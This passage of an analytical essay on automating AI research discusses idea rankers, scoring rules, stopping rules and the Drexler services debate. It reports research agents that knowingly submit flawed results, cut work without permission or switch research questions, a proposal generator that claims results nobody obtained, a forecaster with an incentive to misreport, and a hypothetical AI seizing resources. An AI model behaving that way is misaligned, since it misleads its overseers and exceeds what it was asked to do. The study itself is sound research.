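where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. Their best-scoring model was right on 71% of pairs about one standard deviation apart and 86% of pairs about two apart. Both figures imply a correlation of about 0.6, rather than the 0.75 that the overall 77% suggests. The best-scored of 100 ideas would then be about 1.5 standard deviations above average, not 1.88. Strict scoring pushes the estimate the other way, so the true figure could lie between them.

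A bigger problem is that research value may not follow a bell curve. A few ideas may be worth more than all the others together, yet pairwise accuracy depends very little on where a ranker places them. One hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs, and the best idea appears in only 99 of them, or 2%. A ranker could put the best idea last, order all the others perfectly, and still be 98% accurate. If only that idea mattered, picking at random would work better than following the ranker.

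Wang and colleagues tested for a mild version of this by having the model choose three of 16 candidates. With records from the same setting, the gain lost by missing the best candidate fell by an average of 58%. Better ranking usually led to better choices, but for one training recipe, records from elsewhere improved the overall order without improving both measures of the choices. None of these experiments included anything like a breakthrough, so they can't show whether a ranker would recognise one.

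The calculation also treats ideas as independent, but AI proposals often resemble one another. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* describes them as clustering around particular kinds of opportunity. If 100 proposals are ten groups of ten near-copies, a ranker that misjudges one member of a group will probably misjudge the rest. A laboratory with the 64% ranker would then effectively be choosing among ten ideas, and the expected value of its choice would be 0.66 instead of 1.07.

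A ranker can also make the same error on ideas that have little else in common. If it favours specialised methods, as Wen and colleagues' system did, it will overrate every specialised method on the list. A longer list is more likely to include an idea that suits this bias, and the problem may get worse once people know that the ranking decides which projects run. Using several rankers helps only if their biases differ.

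Finally, a ranker trained on benchmark results learns only from questions that have benchmarks. Wen and colleagues removed papers about rethinking or understanding existing methods, because these often have no winner to predict. They would probably have removed a study of why late training text affects a model more than early text, even if it led to several better training methods. Mule and colleagues likewise needed a leaderboard for every pair.

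Even for questions with benchmarks, such a ranker compares only ideas that share a goal. The text-order team could ask it whether to save the edited text for the last tenth of training or the last fifth. If the team were choosing between work on text order and work on long documents, the two projects would have different benchmarks, and the ranker's training data would not include how many points on one are worth a point on the other.

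## How a ranking service is trained and scored

A ranker could compare a project on text order with one on long documents if it were trained on something other than benchmark results, such as expert opinions or citations, which are available for both. The laboratory most wants to predict how much each direction will contribute to the field in the long run, but that is known too late to use for training. Developers therefore use quicker substitutes, and each has gaps that a proposal writer can exploit.

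| Target | When the answer arrives | What it leaves out | How a proposal could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert approval | Minutes to weeks | Whether the idea works | Sound ambitious and concrete |
| Citations | One to several years | Late recognition, and work that others use without citing | Follow a popular topic and claim strong results |
| Benchmark results | Minutes to months | Questions without a benchmark | Fit the method to the test |
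| Long-run contribution | A decade or more | Little, in principle | Promise benefits too distant to check |

### Approval, citations and lasting value

Expert approval is quick to collect because nobody has to run an experiment, but a ranker trained on it learns what persuades experts. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) discusses Dominion, a tabletop game with plenty of strategy advice online. He argues that language models can write compelling advice about the game without being able to play it well, because their training rewards advice that looks good rather than strategies that win. A ranker trained on approval could favour good-looking proposals for the same reason.

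Developers often replace the experts with language models, and the results then depend heavily on which model they choose. Kale and colleagues trained a model to generate ideas, then used several OpenAI models to rate whether each of its 7,472 ideas was impactful compared with a real paper's idea for the same goal. GPT-4.1 rated 82% of the ideas as impactful, while GPT-5.1 rated 20% as impactful. Both gave this rating to more of the trained model's ideas than the untrained model's, so the evidence that training helped is stronger than the evidence for either percentage.

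Citations depend on what other researchers did with a paper, so a good first impression counts for less, but they accumulate slowly. Kale and colleagues collected citation counts in March 2026 and left out papers published after 2024, which had not had enough time to be cited. They then divided each count by the paper's age in years, which undervalues work that the field is slow to notice. Suppose a paper gets two citations a year for two years, then 100 a year for the next eight. After two years it averages 2 a year, which they class as low impact. After ten it averages about 80, twice their threshold for very high impact.

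Approval and citations overlap more than one might expect. Tong and colleagues found that their best citation-trained judge also picked the paper with the higher peer-review scores in 88.5% of pairs, and the one with more online attention in 86.3%. All three measures may partly reflect quality, but reviewers, citing authors and people online may also be responding to confident wording in the abstract. The judge read the abstracts too, so the test can't separate these explanations. Kale and colleagues suspect that a judge trained this way relies on surface cues, such as a popular topic or the wording of the results in the abstract. Tong and colleagues' tests on pairs with similar topics address the concern about popularity but not the one about wording.

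Wording is also the easiest thing for a proposal service to change. One of the sample proposals from Kale and colleagues' generator is for a system that detects attempts to fool face recognition. It names the system and claims state-of-the-art performance on two datasets, although nobody had built it. The untrained model's proposal for the same goal makes no such claim. One sample doesn't show how common this is, but Kale and colleagues had designed their training data to exclude results, so such claims may be hard to remove. They also trained the ranker and the generator on separate papers to stop the generator from exploiting anything the ranker had memorised, but the generator could still learn phrases that the ranker overrates.

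Long-run contribution would be harder to fake, but research on language models provides almost no data on it for training. GPT-2 is less than eight years old, so most research on such models has no ten-year record. Older fields have longer records, but someone still has to decide how much credit an early idea deserves for the work that followed. A laboratory could use prizes or textbook mentions instead, but these are a delayed form of expert approval.

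### Research optimised against benchmarks

Automated research relies heavily on benchmark results because they come from experiments rather than opinions and often arrive within hours. Reed thinks this reliance will limit what such research can achieve. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Reed disputes the common expectation that AI systems will become superhuman at nearly everything soon after they automate AI research. He thinks AI systems become good at what they practise, and that for most work, companies have only descriptions of the task and no record of people doing it. Learning more from each example won't help if there are no examples. He doubts that simulation can fill the gap, because automated researchers can't tell whether they have succeeded at a task they don't yet understand. Some of the information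 they need also doesn't exist until customers make choices in a real market. A data centre full of automated researchers, cut off from the economy, would therefore raise its benchmark scores without becoming much better at most real work.

Reed's most concrete evidence comes from SWE-bench, a test in which models fix problems in real software. According to Reed, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept. This is good evidence that the benchmark overstates what models can do, but weaker evidence that progress on it is illusory. If maintainers would accept half of the passing fixes both before and after a model improves, doubling the score still doubles the number of useful fixes. Reed's argument holds only if that share falls as scores rise, and he gives no figures over time.

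Reed's conclusion is more convincing for drone design and running a large company, two of his examples, because an AI laboratory has no good way to check its progress there. In AI research, it can try a new method on a larger model and see whether the gain survives. Sometimes it doesn't, as when the methods that Anthropic's agents found failed to transfer cleanly to larger models. But Wang and colleagues found that experiments in one setting usually improved forecasts in others, so research results carry over to some extent. Reed calls part of his case a guess, and he accepts that wide use of AI in the economy would supply the missing information.

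Reed thinks AI companies need real users as a source of problems, because otherwise they will have no good targets to optimise. This may be the most useful part of his argument for a laboratory choosing directions. A ranker trained on benchmark results can't supply those problems. Complaints that a model keeps giving wrong answers about chemistry might give the text-order team a better reason for its project than any existing leaderboard.

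### The outcomes nobody sees

Experts can rate ideas that nobody tries, but every other target requires someone to try the idea. Once the laboratory uses a ranking to choose which ideas to run, nobody learns how the rejected ones would have done. If the ranker puts text order 60th out of 100 and the laboratory runs only the top ten, the team will never find out whether that rank was fair.

This makes the ranker hard to check. Of the 4,950 pairs among 100 ideas, the laboratory knows both outcomes for only 45, less than 1%. Those pairs are also unusually difficult because the ranker gave both ideas high scores, so a good ranker could look mediocre on them.

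A laboratory that tests only the ideas its ranker rates highly corrects some of the ranker's mistakes and never notices others. Suppose the ranker gives new network designs a 30% chance of success when the true chance is 5%, and gives ideas about data order a 5% chance when the true chance is 30%. The laboratory runs the network designs, sees most of them fail and lowers its estimate. It never runs the ideas about data order, so the ranker continues to underrate them.

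### When a forecaster gains a reason to steer

Missing outcomes can also reward dishonesty. Suppose a forecaster knows that direction A has a 50% chance of success and direction B has a 10% chance. The laboratory runs whichever direction the forecaster rates higher. It then penalizes the forecaster by the squared error (f − y)², where f is the rating of the direction it ran and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

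Squared error normally rewards honesty. If a direction's true chance of success is p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − p) + (p − f)²

The p(1 − p) term comes from the project's unpredictability, and the (p − f)² term comes from the gap between the rating f and the true probability p. A forecaster who can't influence which project runs can reduce only the gap, and an honest rating makes it zero.

In this example the ratings also decide which project runs. If the forecaster honestly rates A at 0.5 and B at 0.1, the laboratory runs A and the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it instead rates A at 0.05, the laboratory runs B and the expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Lying cuts the forecaster's expected penalty by almost two-thirds, but it also lowers the laboratory's chance of success from 50% to 10%. The laboratory is unlikely to catch the lie, because it never runs A and B's rating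 was accurate.

A penalty like this favours whatever is easiest to predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, give an extreme example using the Brier score, a version of squared error in which higher is better. The best option has m equally likely outcomes, while another option is certain to turn out badly. An honest expert expects a score of 1/m for recommending the best option and 1 for the bad one. In research, the forecaster would expect a perfect score on a project that is certain to fail. Its expected score would be lowest on a project with even odds, although the laboratory would learn the most from that project's result about whether the idea works.

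The temptation is different when forecasters earn money by improving on one another's forecasts. Robin Hanson proposed such a scheme, called a decision market, in 1999. Experts forecast the result of every option, the decision maker uses the final forecasts to choose, and the market cancels forecasts about the options not chosen. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how this can go wrong for a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports this, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because they haven't improved the wind forecast. If the expert reports 1/3 for solar but claims that wind is certain to lose money, the company chooses solar. The expert then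 expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast, and the company has made the worse investment.

In 2010, Othman and Sandholm showed that if a decision maker's choice follows automatically from one expert's forecast, no scoring rule can make honesty the expert's uniquely best policy. Chen and colleagues, who credit them with first noticing the problem, proved a similar result for markets, where honesty can be uniquely best only if every option has some chance of being chosen. Suppose two experts disagree only about an option that the laboratory will never run. They expect the same score from any given report, so the same report is best for both of them. It can't be honest for both, because they disagree.

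### Running some lower-ranked ideas

The remedy is to run lower-ranked ideas occasionally and count their results for more. When the laboratory runs a direction, it divides the squared error by the probability that it would have chosen that direction:

penalty = (f − y)² / (probability of running the direction)

Suppose the laboratory runs the higher-rated direction 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. An honest forecaster expects a penalty of

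0.9 × (0.25 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.09 / 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34

The probabilities cancel out, so the forecaster's expected penalty includes the full penalty for both directions, whichever one the laboratory prefers. Rating A at 0.05 now raises the expected penalty by the square of the error, 0.45² ≈ 0.20, to about 0.54, so the forecaster does better by rating A honestly.

Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If the assistant might mark any question, and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked, students have a reason to prepare for all of them.

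The laboratory pays for this honesty by sometimes running a project that it expects to be worse. It can make this rare, but then the penalties become erratic:

| How often the laboratory runs the lower-rated direction | Chance that the project succeeds | Largest penalty for an honest forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.6% | 81 |
| 10% | 46% | 8.1 |
| 50% | 30% | 1.6 |

The largest penalty comes when the laboratory runs B and B succeeds. At 1%, this happens once in a thousand projects, and that one result gives an honest forecaster the same penalty as about 240 average projects. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) adds that the decision maker can also face large worst-case losses. The scores still average out over enough projects, but a ranker learning from such erratic scores would need a great many of them.

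A long list of candidates makes this worse. If the laboratory has 100 ideas and splits a 10% chance evenly among the 99 that didn't rank first, it multiplies the score of any one of them by 990. Chen and colleagues point out that a decision maker can set the probabilities after seeing the forecasts, so the laboratory could give more of that 10% to promising ideas and very little to hopeless ones, though it still can't set any of them to zero.

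A laboratory can choose experiments at random when each takes five minutes, but it is much less likely to accept a random choice that puts three months of computing into text order instead of a project with better odds of success.

### Selling shares and predicting pilot runs

A laboratory that always wants to run the most promising idea could give its adviser a stake in the result. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that if a decision maker always follows an expert's recommendation, every scoring rule that rewards honest advice is equivalent to giving or selling the expert shares in the project.

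In the example, suppose a full share pays $1 if the direction succeeds, and the laboratory sells it in small fractions at a price that rises steadily from $0 to $1 a share. An expert who recommends A buys half the share, stopping when the price reaches 50 cents. That costs 12.5 cents in total and pays 25 cents on average, for an expected profit of 12.5 cents. An expert who recommended B would buy only a tenth of the share, for an expected profit of half a cent. The expert therefore recommends A, and buying half the share reveals that A has a 50% chance.

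But shares can reveal only the expected value of the recommended project. A certain gain of 1 unit and a 10% chance of 10 units have the same expected value, so the expert has no incentive to say which one the laboratory is getting. With several experts, the laboratory also has to stop them from betting against the project, because they could then profit from its failure. For a trained ranker, the equivalent of shares is a reward whenever its recommended project does well. This rewards good advice, but also anything else the ranker can do to make the project look successful.

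Wang and Pfeiffer suggest scoring forecasters on a proxy, meaning something the laboratory will observe whatever it decides. The text-order team could run a small pilot of every idea and have the ranker predict the pilot results. The ranker's score would no longer depend on which full project went ahead, so the laboratory could always choose the most promising one.

In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, the proxy was favourable two-thirds of the time for a good option and one-third of the time for a bad one. At those rates, honest forecasts for the pilots would be 50% for direction A and about 37% for B. These forecasts are closer together than the directions' real chances of success, but they put the directions in the same order. The simulated forecasters learned to help a decision maker choose about as well as a calculation using all the available information. A real pilot may be a poorer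 guide than the simulated proxy. For example, if text order matters only in large models, a ranker could predict every small pilot perfectly and still rank the idea too low.

### Fixed records and live results

A ranker can end up steering without understanding any of this. Wang and Pfeiffer's experiments, including earlier ones in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022), used simple programs that adjusted their forecasts according to the scores they received. Suppose a laboratory tests two versions of a ranker for three months each, lets each choose projects, and keeps the one with the lower average penalty. An honest version chooses projects like A and averages 0.25. A version that underrates uncertain projects chooses ones like B and averages 0.09, so the laboratory keeps it even though it gives worse advice. Training that rewards a ranker for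 low error on the projects it selects has the same effect in smaller steps.

A ranker trained once on past results has no such incentive. For example, the predictions of Wen and colleagues' system couldn't change which published pairs it was scored on, so it could improve its score only by becoming more accurate.

Many laboratories will probably do something in between and retrain their ranker on recent projects that it helped to choose. If training uses those projects as a fixed set of records, it still rewards accuracy on each one and adds no incentive to steer. But the records will still lack the rejected ideas, so the ranker can continue to underrate them. The incentive to steer returns if the laboratory compares versions of the ranker by their scores on the projects each one selected. Scoring every version on the same finished projects avoids this. If only B was run, both versions in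 the example score 0.09, so the dishonest one has no advantage.

### How long a fixed ranker stays accurate

A ranker that never learns from its own advice will eventually go out of date. Tong and colleagues gave some idea of how fast this happens by testing their judges on papers from 2025, after the training data ended. Judges built on Alibaba's Qwen3 models did slightly better on these papers than on the main test. Those built on the older Qwen2.5 models did about seven or eight points worse, except the smallest, which improved.

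The two tests used different papers, so neither change measures ageing alone. But both families were trained on the same kind of data and given the same tests, which makes the difference between them harder to dismiss. The Qwen3 models may have contained more information about recent research. If so, a laboratory could keep a ranker current partly by moving it to a newer language model, even without new ranking data. Memorisation of the test papers is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the special training still helped on papers that came out after the underlying models.

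A year is a short test, and the judges predicted citations. What gets cited may change more slowly than what works best. A ranker trained on benchmark results could become outdated faster, because researchers abandon benchmarks once models reach the top scores. If AI speeds up research, the field will change more in each year the ranker goes without retraining.

A fixed ranker can also lose accuracy when the proposals change, even if the field does not. Tong and colleagues and Kale and colleagues each trained an idea generator, but neither group could check whether its ranker was as accurate on the generator's ideas as on human papers, because nobody had tried those ideas.

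Projects chosen at random would help a laboratory detect both problems. The ranker has no influence over which ones run, so they are a fair sample that includes ideas it would have rejected. But the laboratory would probably need a few dozen such projects to notice even a fall in pairwise accuracy from 77% to 64%. A team running five-minute experiments could collect those results in an afternoon, while a laboratory that starts ten large projects a year would need several years, even if it chose them all at random.

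## Deciding when to abandon a direction

A ranking service helps only until a project starts, but the laboratory must keep deciding whether to continue. The text-order team began with a proposal and perhaps a forecast. Over several months, it found a gain on science and a small loss on coding, then a smaller science gain with a larger model. After each result, the team could have stopped, continued or changed the plan.

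Disappointing results are hard to interpret, because the fault may lie in the idea or in its execution. For example, if reordering text doesn't help, the order may not matter, or a bug may have shuffled the text again. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that an observation may change confidence in a single parameter, a whole theory, an experimental method or a source of data.

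How much a failure counts against an idea depends on how good the test was. Suppose an idea has a 30% chance of being right, and the test never shows an effect when the idea is wrong. If the test detects a real effect 80% of the time, a negative result lowers the chance to about 8%. If it detects a real effect 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 26%.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ignored this difference. The agent tested a method for guiding a robot's grip, but used tiny images and only 12 passes through the training data, while the original researchers used 139. The grip failed every time, and the agent declared the hypothesis false, although the published method succeeds 82% to 91% of the time.

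An unexpected result can also be worth more than the original goal. If the science gain fades in larger models but the coding loss appears at every size, the team may have discovered that text seen late in training displaces what a model learned earlier, which would matter to anyone who trains language models. A team that watched only the science score would drop the project and miss this finding.

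### A stopping rule

Suppose, for example, that a direction is viable with probability 0.3. A viable direction succeeds at random at a rate of 0.5 a month, so success takes two months on average. A direction that isn't viable never succeeds. The project costs 1 unit a month, and success is worth V units and ends the project.

A viable direction has a probability of e^(−0.5t) of producing no success in t months, while for an unviable one that probability is 1. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the direction is still viable after t months without success:

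p(t) = 0.3e^(−0.5t) / (0.3e^(−0.5t) + 0.7)

This starts at 0.30 and falls to 0.21 after one month, 0.14 after two and 0.09 after three. Over the next moment, the chance of success per month is p(t) × 0.5, so the team should continue while

p(t) × 0.5 × V > 1

If V is 10, the team should continue while p(t) is above 0.2, which means stopping after about 1.1 months without success. If V is 20, the threshold is 0.1 and the team should stop after about 2.7 months. For a starting probability p₀, a success rate λ and a monthly cost c, the stopping time is

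T = (1/λ) × ln[(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) × (λV/c − 1)]

If T isn't positive, or λV is no more than c, the project isn't worth starting.

The rule is exact in this example, although a rule based only on the next moment would usually be short-sighted. The only good news here is success, which ends the project, and every month without it makes the direction look worse. A direction that isn't worth another day now therefore won't be worth one later. If the team could also get encouraging early results, it should sometimes continue below the threshold, because an unpromising month of work could revive the project.

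The rule doesn't include money the team has already spent. A team that follows it perfectly still abandons 58% of viable directions when V is 10, and 26% when V is 20. So if another laboratory later succeeds with an idea the team dropped, that doesn't show the team was wrong to drop it.

### Where the numbers come from

A bounded tool can calculate the stopping time instantly. But somebody has to supply the inputs, and the answer is sensitive to them.

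| Change to the example with V = 10 | When to stop |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.1 months |
| The chance that the direction is viable is 0.25 | 0.6 months |
| The chance that the direction is viable is 0.5 | 2.8 months |
| Success comes at a rate of 0.25 a month | Don't start |
| Success is worth 20 | 2.7 months |
| The machines could earn a net 0.25 a month elsewhere | 0.5 months |

Few researchers could reliably tell a 25% chance from a 30% chance, yet dropping from 30% to 25% nearly halves the time worth spending on the project. A team that assumes 25% when the true chance is 30% loses about a fifth of its expected profit.

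Estimating each input takes taste. The starting probability and the success rate are forecasts, and a ranking service with good records could help with both. The value of success depends on how much the result would matter, which is harder to learn from past experiments. The last row of the table depends on every other project the laboratory could run, so a team that understands text order well can still stop at the wrong time because it has misjudged the work on long documents.

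### Dropping the weaker half

A laboratory testing many ideas at once can drop the weak ones without estimating any of these numbers. In successive halving, a method for tuning hyperparameters, engineers give every candidate a short trial, discard the worse half, double the trial length and repeat until one candidate is left.

If 64 ideas each get a 1-unit trial, the first round uses 64 units. In the second round, 32 ideas get 2 units each, which again uses 64. All six rounds together use 384 units, whereas giving every idea the 32-unit trial from the final round would use 2,048.

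Successive halving works well when short trials put ideas in roughly the same order as long ones. Suppose saving the edited text for last lowers a small model's score by half a point but raises a large model's by three. Successive halving will probably discard the idea in the first round, and nobody will run the trial that would have shown its value. Smaller errors also accumulate. An idea with a 90% chance of surviving each round has a 53% chance of surviving all six.

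A variant called Hyperband reduces this risk by running the process several times, sometimes with fewer ideas and longer first trials. This takes more compute, and someone still has to judge how long a trial must run before text order could have a visible effect.

Successive halving also compares ideas only with one another, so it discards half of them even if all are good and produces a winner even if all are worthless. It can't be used to determine whether the laboratory should abandon the whole list and work on something else.

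### How research agents abandon and persist

There is little evidence on how AI agents decide when to abandon a direction. Most of the agents studied worked for hours or days, not months. The studies mostly label behaviour in the records of finished runs, and nobody continued the abandoned approaches to find out whether dropping them was a mistake.

Logs from Kirgis and colleagues' study show that both agents stopped exploring early. One had to find a way to detect when new data differ from a model's training data. It rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before its deadline, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The other agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five because its first method gave some positive results and it ignored the alternatives.

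Both agents began with their most ambitious idea, so their weak tests eliminated the best ideas first and left them working on the dullest. The task also required a paper and gave them no option to report failure, which may have encouraged the negative result.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested more agents on more problems. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 135 papers with no time limit, and none met every condition.

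The researchers also read the records of 64 runs. In 34, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but documented the shortfall or accepted a poor solution instead of fixing the problem. In 21, the agent reduced the work without permission, for example by running fewer experiments or pursuing a narrower objective.

These counts don't separate quitting too early from persisting too long. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol made substantial attempts to improve its method, found that it still did worse than the existing one on three new materials, and wrote the paper anyway. The agent kept its method but gave up on its goal. A scientist had fixed the direction, so an agent that correctly judged it hopeless would also have counted as failing.

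Giving an agent more time doesn't seem to help much. Lee and colleagues found almost no relationship between how long a given agent worked and how many of the scientists' conditions it met. *ResearchGym* (2026) resumed its agent's best run on each task with another 12 hours and $10 to spend on the model. The results didn't improve, and most runs levelled off while the agent spent the extra time on retries.

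Agents often identify a serious flaw in their own work and report their conclusion anyway. Fei and colleagues ran eight combinations of model and software on 100 tasks based on published papers, then used an AI judge to examine all 800 results. The judge found this behavior in 82.5% of them. The researchers had compared the judge's labels with those of experts on 50 runs.

The judge recorded far fewer cases of stopping early, sticking to a failed approach or adjusting minor details, which together made up roughly 390 of the 12,712 failures it found. The researchers have less confidence in the labels for this group of failures, including the unrepaired flaws, because assigning them requires more judgement than, say, spotting a mismatch between code and report.

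An agent can diagnose a problem correctly and still work on the wrong thing. In one case, an agent had to estimate physical quantities in six problems and was scored on its average across them. It noticed that one problem, at −12.1, was pulling the average down, and tried once more to fix it. It then switched to a problem it was already doing well on and raised that score from 0.38 to 0.79. This added 0.07 to the average, while halving the deficit on the bad problem would have added about 1.

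Agents also change the research question. In a run on battery degradation, an agent read a paper whose method suited the task but chose to study a different question. When its hypothesis failed, it reinterpreted the result within the new question and never returned to the original one.

Part of the explanation may be that agents don't let evidence change their beliefs. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 25,000 runs on tasks such as identifying chemicals and working out hidden circuits. Agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of the records, and revised a belief because a result contradicted it in only 26%. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS, so newer ones may do better.

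*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) found a similar problem by changing the data and checking whether the answers changed. Claude agents averaged 95% accuracy, but only 41% when the score also required answers to depend on the evidence. They responded more to reversed evidence when the researchers hid the gene names, which suggests that prior knowledge was overriding data they could analyse. In the stopping example, an agent like this would still give the direction about a 30% chance of being viable after months of failure.

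### A fresh reviewer at intervals

A laboratory could separate the decision to stop a project from the work on it. Once a month, it could give the project record to a bounded AI tool with no memory of the project. The tool would estimate the chance of success, compare the project with others waiting for the machines, recommend whether to continue, and then shut down.

In the stopping example, a new reviewer would be at no disadvantage, because the chance that the direction is viable depends only on the starting estimates and the number of months without success. These fit on one line of the record.

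Monthly reviews would also reduce expected profit by less than 1%, whether V is 10 or 20, provided the reviewer asks whether the whole of the next month is worthwhile. This reviewer would stop the project after one month when V is 10 and after three when V is 20. If the reviewer looked only a moment ahead when V is 10, it would find p(t) just above 0.2 after one month, let the project run for another month, and lose about half of the expected profit.

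Real records are incomplete. Suppose a bug made the first month's experiments worthless, and the agent knows this but never wrote it down. The direction still has a 30% chance of being viable, but the reviewer, working from the record, would calculate 21% and stop the project too soon.

Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, writes in its essay *You and Your Research Agent* that much of the useful context in research is hard for an agent to see, including chat discussions of old results and ideas that people have already tried and know aren't worth pursuing. Goodfire also thinks that knowing when to accept a negative result takes intuition that current models lack. A fresh reviewer built on the same model would presumably lack it too.

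Better records would solve part of the problem. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol that makes an agent state how likely it thinks each hypothesis is and tie every later change to a specific piece of evidence. Agents that only planned their work ran tests but never explicitly updated a belief. A reviewer could use the protocol's record to check whether the agent had reacted sensibly to each failure. The reviewer should also see the raw results, because if the agent has dismissed the half-point drop in coding as noise, it may leave the drop out of its summary.

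A continuing agent's memory may also be less useful than it seems. Language-model agents have to compress or discard old material during long projects, so they already rely on their own notes. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, a software fault reset one agent 14 times and the other five times, and each time the agent resumed from its files and a short summary. The two agents' papers were bad in similar ways, so the extra resets did no obvious harm, although two runs are weak evidence.

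A fresh reviewer has no past decision to defend, but in one experiment an AI model in that position was, if anything, slightly worse at cutting losses. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) gave OpenAI's o4-mini a business exercise that earlier researchers had used to show that people put more money into their own failing choices. The model had to divide $20 million between two divisions of a company, one of which had received an earlier investment and done badly. On average, it gave that division $4.65 million if it had made the earlier investment itself and $5.18 million if a predecessor had.

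The model behaved very differently when the prompt put it under pressure. Told that it was an executive who had championed a failing division for over two decades and whose personal finances depended on it, the model gave that division 69% of the money. When two copies of the model discussed the decision as equals, they increased their commitment in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one decided and the other advised. These results come from one older model on a business problem, so the percentages may not apply to research. The results are still a reason to leave the agent's requests for more time out of the record, and not to have the agent and the reviewer decide jointly.

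Srinivasan and Paragiri built something close to this design in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026). A separate program monitored an agent improving a model of wildfires, and sent a summary to an AI judge whenever the agent reached a decision point. In one run, two versions had almost identical overall scores, 0.6774 and 0.6767, but the higher-scoring version did much worse in boreal forests. The judge rejected that version, and the run accepted the other. In two further runs, the program made the agent continue after the agent had tried to stop.

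The agent and the judge both used GPT-5.5, so an outside check can apparently help without a better model. But the clearest evidence comes from one run, and one of the extended searches still ended with the original model. In all of these examples, the program rejected a candidate or prolonged the search. None shows it instructing an agent to abandon a direction, which is the decision a laboratory would most want from a periodic reviewer.

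Ríos-García and colleagues give some reason for doubt. They found that the software around a model accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. However, they compared two standard ways of running an agent, and neither included an outside reviewer who could end a project.

In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents could respond to each rejection by adding more caveats. A reviewer with authority over them could have forced a new approach or ended the work. But both final papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate, and the study can't show whether its AI reviewers would have recognised a promising project.

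A fair test would collect the records of many projects every month and ask both the continuing agent and a fresh reviewer whether to stop. The researchers would then have to continue every project, including those that both recommended abandoning, to find out which succeed. None of these studies did that, so nobody yet knows whether a fresh reviewer would decide as well as a good continuing agent. A fresh reviewer could match the agents in these studies much more easily, since many of them ignored problems they had already found.

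## The argument that a service for improving AI is a general agent

Proposal tools, rankers and reviewers all work on tasks that somebody else has set. Drexler's model treats general intelligence as a collection of such bounded services, but critics doubt that the whole collection can work only on tasks set by others. If a laboratory asks only for better AI systems, something has to decide whether to work on text order or long documents, which tools to use, and when to change direction. Whatever makes those decisions may be the general agent that Drexler's model was meant to make unnecessary.

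The objection has three premises:

1. "Improve AI systems" names no fixed task, so whoever carries it out must choose research directions.
2. Choosing directions well takes broad knowledge, long-range planning and the allocation of other services.
3. A system that does all of this and acts on its choices is in effect a general agent, whether it has one part or many.

This argument is reconstructed from several critics, each of whom made only part of it. Nate Soares, whom Drexler quotes, gave a well-known example of an open task: a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments, since the instruction rules out neither. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that combining services for new tasks would require a planner with a broad understanding of the world. Two writers on AI, Scott Alexander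 and Gwern, gave reasons to think that choosing what to examine is part of intelligence. The premise about the whole system is closest to a question from the cryptographer Wei Dai, who asked why somebody couldn't make a general agent by connecting a few services.

### Whether "improve AI systems" is one task

Drexler answers the cancer example by arguing that no one would need to give the whole task to a single AI system. Biomedical research is already divided among people who develop techniques, model biological systems, run experiments, manage projects, review competing proposals, treat patients or regulate the results. Different AI systems could take over different roles and coordinate their work without any of them having the goal of curing cancer.

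AI research could work the same way. One service might sort users' complaints and report that the laboratory's models make many mistakes in chemistry. A proposal service could suggest saving edited text for last, a ranker could compare that idea with others, and a budgeting service could assign the machines. The laboratory would have a new research direction even though nobody had told any of these services to improve AI.

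This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a single component must take on the open-ended task. But someone or something still has to choose the direction. If the budgeting service gives more weight to complaints about chemistry than about coding, either a person chose those weights or another service did, and then we have to ask how that service chose them.

The comparison with medicine also supports Drexler's argument less than it seems to, because it is most reassuring about fields where people already have to approve the dangerous steps. He points out that law, regulation and institutional rules usually require people to oversee research spending, experiments on living subjects and clinical use, so oversight is part of the job. Those rules would stop a system that planned to kidnap test subjects. But most experiments in AI research face no equivalent rules, and Drexler thinks basic AI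 research needs very little human intervention.

He also found it difficult to imagine developers treating all of cancer research as one task for a generic system to learn. His doubt was reasonable in 2019, but general-purpose models now attempt whole research projects, as in Kirgis and colleagues' study, though they don't yet do them well. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that the shortcomings come from how developers train and deploy these systems, so larger models and better tools won't be enough. It lists problem selection among the unsolved challenges and recommends using AI as a collaborator, with people keeping at least one of several jobs, such as specifying the problem or interpreting the results.

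Ngo doubts that complex work divides as neatly as Drexler thinks. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and that impression kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could hold this impression and pass it to another that did the writing. A researcher's sense of why the half-point drop in coding matters could be equally hard to pass on.

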